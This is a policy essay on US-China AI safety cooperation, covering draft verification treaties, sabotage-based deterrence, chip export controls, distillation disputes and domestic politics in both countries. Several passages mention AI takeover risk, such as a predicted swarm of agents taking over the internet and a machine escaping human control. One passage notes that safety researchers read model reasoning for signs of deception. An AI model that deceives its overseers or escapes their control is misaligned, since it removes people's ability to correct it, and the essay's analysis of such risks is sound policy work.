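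The Open Skies Treaty shows how a country can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets. Before a flight, the observed country may search the aircraft to check that it is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors. It may also insist that the visitors use an aircraft it supplies. A country that opened a data centre could similarly examine the inspectors' equipment or provide its own. But aerial photographs can show only buildings and power lines, not what the chips inside are calculating. The treaty has also lost its two most important members, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

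Other nuclear agreements have ended. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Verification gives warning of a violation, but it cannot make a government stay in an agreement it no longer wants.

China was not a party to any of these treaties, but it has accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors mostly visit chemical plants, however, and opening the data centres of the country's leading AI companies would be a much larger step.

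### The staged agreement of 2025

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join. An executive council, initially consisting of only those two countries, would decide by consensus. A technical body would keep the chip registers, monitor training runs and test models.

The full treaty would begin only at the fourth of six stages, because the authors accept that neither government wants it now:

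| Stage | What the countries would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declare some uses of AI off limits, promise not to start AI cyber attacks on power grids or hospitals, and begin research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure lines between officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, and announce large training runs in advance |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and try out ways of checking what chips are doing |
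| 4 | Put the full treaty into effect |
| 5 | Use the time to work on alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely |

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to one item from the second stage, a channel for AI incidents. They had not announced any joint research on verification, which is part of the first stage. That research would not commit either country to a limit, and both would need its results to judge whether a limit was worth having.

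The draft offers a practical solution for Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same kind of arrangement for its chip factories.

The draft's rule on challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at another member's request, also looks weak. The executive council must approve these inspections by consensus, so China could apparently block a visit to a Chinese site, and the United States could block a visit to an American one. A treaty between rivals who distrust each other needs a rule that lets inspectors in without the suspected country's consent, or at least treats a refusal as evidence against that country.

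Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up some benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, governments might abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and the United States would lose its lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. A reader who puts the chance far lower would probably reject the treaty but might still want its first two stages, which also help against accidents and cyber attacks.

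Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". They argue that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it could bring. They want the two governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country, give the merged lab more resources than any competitor, and divide the computing power for running its models roughly equally, so that neither country would fall behind or have a reason to race.

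Goldstein and Salib's plan keeps the benefits of AI but still requires verification. They ask what would stop a country from secretly developing a better model than the one it shares, and answer that the joint laboratory would be the best in the world. Each government could be sure of that only by counting chips to confirm that the other had no larger project elsewhere. Governments that could agree to merge their best laboratories would also have already solved most of the political problem.

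### Calls to slow down, and Beijing's response

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated global slowdown, which brought the idea much closer to official politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) reports that he predicted a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slow down. He wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep American restrictions on chips because he thought a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

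Two days later, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He criticised Amodei's approach but did not deny the risk.

Several Chinese commentators went further in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. They claimed that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

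Other reactions were milder. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Guardian report, quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who says China is not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms because it sees such a slowdown as an attempt to lock in their advantage. Enikos also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who finds more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

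The broadest assessment is the Carnegie Endowment's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026). It finds that Chinese officials have pushed back against a slowdown, while people in Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of one but do not reject it. It finds much the same reaction in the United States.

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't slow down is much less certain than the people who repeat it suppose. Chinese sceptics have not agreed to slow down, but they could change their minds if the facts change.

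Verification could address some of the concerns of Chinese sceptics. Ma expects American companies to keep running while others slow down, and in a stag hunt a country that believes this should race. He might change his mind if Chinese inspectors could see that the largest American training runs had stopped, but an essay by an American executive will not persuade him. Inspections in China could likewise reassure Americans, since Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

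Inspectors could not settle the dispute over American chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the computing power for it. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports one scholar's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The same scholar argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A slowdown that froze the American lead and kept the chip controls would invite the same objection from Beijing. The two governments could instead agree to stop at the same test result or the same size of training run, which would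 leave China free to catch up to that point.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a way to restrain both countries without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each country knows its data centres are vulnerable, none would try. Hatz notes that MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy for the United States, along with making American AI more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

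The proposal is attractive because it needs no inspectors or promises, and governments already spy on each other and break into each other's computers. Sabotage of this kind has also happened before. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010.

But Israel and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which suggests that the sabotage had only delayed the programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

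MAIM also lacks the enormous penalty that makes nuclear deterrence work. Suppose a government would gain *G* by winning and lose *L* if a rival sabotaged its project. If *q* is the chance that the rival finds and stops the project, the attempt is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, so the threat deters only if *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and the loss of a data centre makes *L* 2, *q* has to exceed 83%. If the penalty were nuclear retaliation, with *L* = 1,000, a 1% chance would be enough. The threat of sabotage therefore deters only if the sabotage is very likely to work. A more destructive threat would deter better, but the government might not believe it, and carrying it out could start a war.

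Supporters of MAIM could answer that a country does not need to deter its rival if it can keep sabotaging the rival's project. But to do that, it has to detect the project in time. A bid for superintelligence may be harder to spot than a missile launch, because from outside it may look like an ordinary data centre serving customers. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless site if it acted on suspicion. MAIM therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty, but has no inspectors to supply it.

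Nobody knows whether a country would retaliate if its AI were sabotaged. Goldstein and Salib call it "hotly contested" whether a country that has fallen behind could disable the leader's AI by force without setting off a full-scale war. Under another proposal in Hatz's review, each country would instead deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If both governments also made that threat, every act of sabotage under MAIM would risk the escalation that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

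The draft treaty would also allow force as a last resort. Members could sabotage or even bomb a project that was building superintelligence if they explained the attack publicly, and the other members would promise not to treat it as aggression. One advantage over MAIM is that both sides would know in advance which activities could provoke an attack. But the treaty would also move each country's AI chips to a limited number of declared sites, partly to make them easier to monitor and disable. Generals in Beijing and Washington would recognize that declaring these sites gives the other side a list of targets.

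## Export controls, research restrictions and domestic politics

Any agreement on AI safety would have to work alongside American rules that aim to slow China down. Beijing calls the chip controls containment, which describes part of their purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the controls aim to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI computing and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities.

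### From the first chip rules to rented computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first broad rules in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI, and the machines that make such chips. The official reason was China's military modernisation, and BIS repeated it a year later in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

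Nvidia responded by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. It cut the speed at which they pass data to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which put them just under the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. In 2023 BIS changed its formula to cover these chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20. In 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and exports to 140 more Chinese organisations.

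From 2025, Washington began to trade the controls away almost as often as it tightened them:

| Control | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: limits on chip sales to most countries, to stop China from using them as a back door | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| Licences for chip design software, 2025 | BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets |
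| Licences for the H20, 2025 | BIS approved sales in August, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025: restrictions on any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one | BIS suspended it that November for a year, after trade talks |
| Near-total ban on the more powerful H200 | Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales case by case, and the government takes 25% |

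China's Commerce Ministry called the Affiliates Rule "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). The United States suspended the rule on 12 November 2025 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension helped establish an unwritten bargain, which *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes as no new American technology restrictions in exchange for Chinese minerals.

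On 16 November 2026, the United States broke with that pattern by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Existing data centres above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is American-owned.

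The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. At half speed, 760 H100s would take a month to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the largest training run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow anyone.

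The export controls also resemble the treaty in the records they require. Exporters have to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Inspectors would want similar records to verify a limit on training runs. But the American records go to the US government and support a restriction on China, so they may make Chinese companies less willing to show their records to anyone.

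### Whether the controls make AI safer

The main safety argument for export controls is that a longer lead gives American developers more time for precautions. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they stretched a five-month lead to seven months, a 40% increase, the race would become safer only if enmity rose by less than 40%. Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, but an assessment that considers only the lead or only the enmity is incomplete.

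A second argument is that the controls give Washington something to offer in return for Chinese safety measures. So far it has used them to obtain magnets, a trade truce and a share of Nvidia's revenue instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), American officials say the controls are not negotiable in talks on AI, although they have negotiated over them in talks on trade. The arrangement to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales may not be legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the export control law forbids fees in connection with licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A court could therefore undo a concession after Beijing had given something in return for it.

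The controls might also keep the number of frontier developers small, which usually makes a race safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. They fall short of nuclear non-proliferation, however, because they do not by themselves let anyone check who uses a chip after it is sold or detect diversion through a third country. Nor have they reduced the number of competing Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all had models at about the same level in spring 2026, and Alibaba reached that level in the summer.

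Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Beijing has told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold no H200s there by late February. But China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

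Chinese self-reliance would also make a future agreement harder to verify. If Chinese factories made most of China's chips, foreign inspectors would have no outside sales records to compare with China's chip register.

China can also retaliate. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and in September 2025 its market regulator found that Nvidia had breached the terms of an earlier merger approval. After the rule on data centres, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

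The controls may have increased the danger from open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that these models, which people can run and adapt locally, became more valuable in China because chips were scarce and access to American models was uncertain. But Chinese companies also publish their models to win customers, so the controls are at most part of the explanation.

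### Whether they slowed Chinese models

The case that the controls work rests on the American lead in AI and on signs that China is short of chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official, credits the controls with helping to produce a seven-month lead. DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. American officials also claim it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips, which would mean Chinese substitutes were not good enough. McGuire thinks closing the loopholes in the controls could extend the lead from months to years.

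Opponents of export controls can point to China's AI releases in the summer of 2026. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* reports five strong Chinese releases in eight weeks, including an Alibaba model that appeared to match Anthropic's best. One complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That is weak evidence about AI, since a company can spend more on research because the controls have cut it off from what it needs.

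A steady lag is weak evidence of whether export controls work, because they may have stopped China from catching up or may have made no difference. Other factors also affect the lag. Distillation shortens it, while Chinese start-ups have much less money than their American competitors, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out.

The rule of November 2026 could provide a better test, because it affected a large source of computing power all at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Within weeks of the rule, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. But American companies tightened their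 defences against distillation at about the same time, so a sudden increase in the lag would have two possible causes.

On this evidence, the export controls have probably limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how large their training runs can be. They have done less to stop those companies from building good models several months after American developers do. This delay is a modest gain for safety, and only if American developers use the time to take precautions.

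### Blacklisted laboratories

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed organisations with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. In both cases it cited support for China's military, and both organisations said the decision had no factual basis.

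The US Commerce Department may have had good grounds for adding Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, but they were two of the most natural Chinese partners for safety work. Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments, and the academy had helped host the meeting where scientists agreed on red lines for AI.

American export rules generally do not cover published research, so an American can discuss a public paper with an engineer at Zhipu, a listed company, or publish a test method that Zhipu then uses. Sending Zhipu an unpublished testing tool could require a licence. Universities and companies often avoid such exchanges altogether because a mistake can be a crime. In May 2019, soon after the Commerce Department listed Huawei, the IEEE, a large engineering society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days,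 after the department confirmed that reviewing was allowed.

Since 2020, the US government has allowed American companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei while working on technical standards, and in 2022 BIS extended this exception to every organisation on the Entity List. The government made the exception because American engineers were staying silent in standards meetings while Huawei's engineers spoke. A common definition of an AI incident might already qualify if the American and Chinese partners wrote it in a recognised standards body.

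Export rules can also apply to foreigners inside the United States. In 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the company could not quickly identify foreign users, particularly those working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. While the order applied, even a British tester would have needed permission to study these models.

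### Visas, grants, data and travel

Since 2020, the United States has refused entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it believes help the Chinese military use civilian technology. In May 2025 Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but Trump later said they were welcome. Chinese researchers cannot rely on either statement when deciding whether to attend a conference in the United States.

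American scientists with federal grants must disclose foreign funding and appointments. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several scientists over undisclosed links to China, and a number of the cases collapsed. Requiring disclosure is reasonable, but the prosecutions gave researchers a reason to avoid Chinese colleagues. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. American AI safety researchers therefore have no official framework to cite when a university lawyer asks why a project with Chinese colleagues is allowed.

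The barriers in China are harder to plan around because some of them are informal. In early 2025, the authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States and, if they went anyway, to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. An American who speaks to a Chinese engineer should expect officials to learn what was said, which is a reason to share nothing that would do harm if they knew it.

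Chinese law also requires companies to pass a security review before they send "important data" abroad, and officials decide what is important. In 2024 the government exempted data produced through academic cooperation, unless it is important or personal. But since 2023 the anti-espionage law has covered any documents or data related to national security, which could include the results of a test for biological weapons. A Chinese tester who wanted to send such results abroad would need written approval, and few officials would gain anything by giving it.

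### Distillation

American companies say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on an industrial scale. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Anthropic and OpenAI describe more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributes all of them to DeepSeek, but Anthropic's accusation in February also covered Moonshot and MiniMax. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the charge. Outsiders cannot check the companies' logs, though three American developers have separately made the same accusation.

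The dispute over distillation makes joint testing look like theft. When someone distills an American model, its developer sees thousands of automated questions covering the model's most valuable skills. A Chinese team testing the same model for dangerous abilities would send much the same traffic. Even if the team had permission, the developer would worry about what happened to the answers afterwards.

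Defences against distillation also make safety research harder. American developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because competitors can train their own models on it. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of deception. A developer could still show it to testers it trusts, but these are unlikely to include testers in China.

Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes financial sanctions and Entity List status for companies that distil American models. This might deter some of these companies, which now face few consequences. But it would also put most of China's leading developers in the same position as Zhipu, leaving American researchers with hardly anyone in Chinese industry to work with. If Washington chose this approach, it could lessen the damage by exempting safety information from the sanctions.

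### Politics in Washington

American politicians risk political attacks for contact with Chinese scientists. Conservatives attacked Bernie Sanders over his panel on Capitol Hill, and they could accuse him of helping China without identifying anything he had given away. A politician has little to say in reply, because the benefit of such a meeting is a slightly lower chance of a disaster, which voters can't see. Most members of Congress can avoid these attacks by not holding such meetings.

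Supporting strict chip controls carries no such risk, and both parties compete to be tougher. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict remote access to American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, while the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had done too little. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

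The administration is divided over chip controls, but not between supporters and opponents of safety talks. Scott Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, pushed for months to tighten the controls, with support from Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who say that Trump approved action three times while Lutnick stalled. When asked about the dispute, Trump said neither view was wrong, describing one as not wanting to "insult China" and the other as getting "down and dirty".

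A scandal ended the deadlock. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting chips to China. American intelligence suspects her of spying for Beijing, an allegation Beijing rejects. Within days, the Commerce Department issued the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and Bessent's own Treasury Department. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong similarly blames domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles".

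If they are right, no Chinese concession on AI safety could have prevented the rule, and none would reliably prevent the next one. The Americans also give conflicting accounts of their own policy. In The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent says Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get nothing better than an H100, though the government had been accepting applications since January to sell China the better H200. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". That should reassure Beijing for a while, but Bessent cannot speak for Congress.

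### Pressures in Beijing, and Taiwan

Xi Jinping has to choose between conflicting interests, although he faces no hostile legislature. Chinese AI developers want better chips now, while Chinese chipmakers benefit when American chips are unavailable. On the day after the November rule, shares in the AI developer Z.ai fell by 6.8%, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Officials who want self-reliance can use each new restriction to argue that China should never depend on Washington, and they can make the same argument against relying on American safety methods.

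Xi also has to respond to restrictions without looking weak or breaking the trade truce. The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing believe divisions within the Trump administration drove the latest rule. That gives them a reason to build a relationship with Trump himself. Doing so may protect the AI dialogue while he remains interested, but it also makes the dialogue depend on a president with two years left in office.

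Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thinks Taiwan is the only subject that may anger Beijing more than the chip controls. The two are connected because American rules restrict which Chinese designers Taiwan's chip factories may serve. From Beijing's point of view, Washington is telling companies on Chinese territory not to sell to Chinese customers. Some analysts also fear that if China no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it would have less to lose from a war over the island.

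The more immediate danger to safety work is another cancelled meeting. Beijing has suspended other talks because of disputes over Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks after the next large US arms sale to Taiwan, whatever a safety proposal contains.

### The fear that the other side will cheat or stall

Each government thinks the other broke a recent promise. American officials complain that rare earth magnets have arrived more slowly and in smaller amounts than China agreed to. Chinese officials say the November rule violated understandings between the two presidents. Neither side has published the exact terms, so both could be sincere.

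American officials also worry that Beijing would use safety talks to buy time, learn how American testing works and ask for chips. They have had trouble inspecting customers of licensed exports in China, so they doubt that inspecting data centres would go better. Chinese officials suspect that American safety measures are a trap. In 2025, after Washington allowed sales of the H20, Beijing raised concerns about the chip's security. The Congressional Research Service thinks China may have been using these "purported" concerns to press for better chips and technical secrets. Beijing could have had real concerns and also used them to bargain, and it would raise the same objection to an American proposal to build compliance checks into chips.

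Political instability makes cheating on an agreement more tempting. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 15% danger of disaster, a country gets 0.70 if both hold back, 0.85 if only it races and 0.60 if both race. If the two countries face this choice every year and race for good once either has cheated, a cheat gains 0.15 in the first year and loses 0.10 in every later year when the agreement would have survived. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the agreement has at least a 60% chance of surviving each year. If cheating stayed hidden for a second year, the agreement would need at least a 77% chance.

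These payoffs are invented, but recent events would make a cautious official doubt that an agreement could meet even the lower figure. The trade truce needs renewal in January, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for only a year, and the United States reversed its policy on the H20 within months. Better verification would help by lowering the survival rate an agreement needs. Agreements that benefit each side immediately would help more, since neither side would have to rely on the agreement lasting until next year.

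In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao similarly considers sweeping agreements unrealistic because the two countries lack trust. She proposes exchanges on testing, work on shared terms, and exercises in which both countries practise responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack. The exercises could be especially useful because each side would see how the other interprets an ambiguous event, without either revealing a model.

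### What a change in a proposal could remove

The author of a safety proposal cannot repeal the chip controls, but can often design a project that avoids the obstacle:

| Obstacle | Change to the proposal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Choose work that needs no restricted chips, and state that it neither alters nor endorses the controls | Beijing's belief that Washington wants to keep China behind |
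| Entity List | Publish the method, or write it in a standards body | Unpublished tools may need a licence |
| Visas and travel | Meet in a third country such as Singapore, or online | Some Chinese staff may not get permission even for that |
| Chinese data rules | Keep test data at home and exchange methods and general results | Officials could still classify the results as important data |
| Distillation | Let each country query only its own models, or use an old open-weight one | Neither side can directly check the other's newest models |
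| Attacks on politicians | Invite both parties, and publish the agenda and the funding | Opponents may attack anyone who attends |
| Fear of stalling | Exchange small pieces at the same time, each useful by itself | Costly limits would still need verification |

The shared method for biological testing would avoid most of these obstacles, but a joint attempt to break through the safeguards of an unreleased American model would face nearly all of them, even if the proposal were reworded.

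Without changing the chip controls, BIS could extend the exception for standards work to a short list of safety information, such as incident reports, general test methods and warnings about dangerous flaws. An American engineer who discovered that a Zhipu model was helping attackers could then send the company the details the same day, without first asking a lawyer whether the warning was an illegal export.
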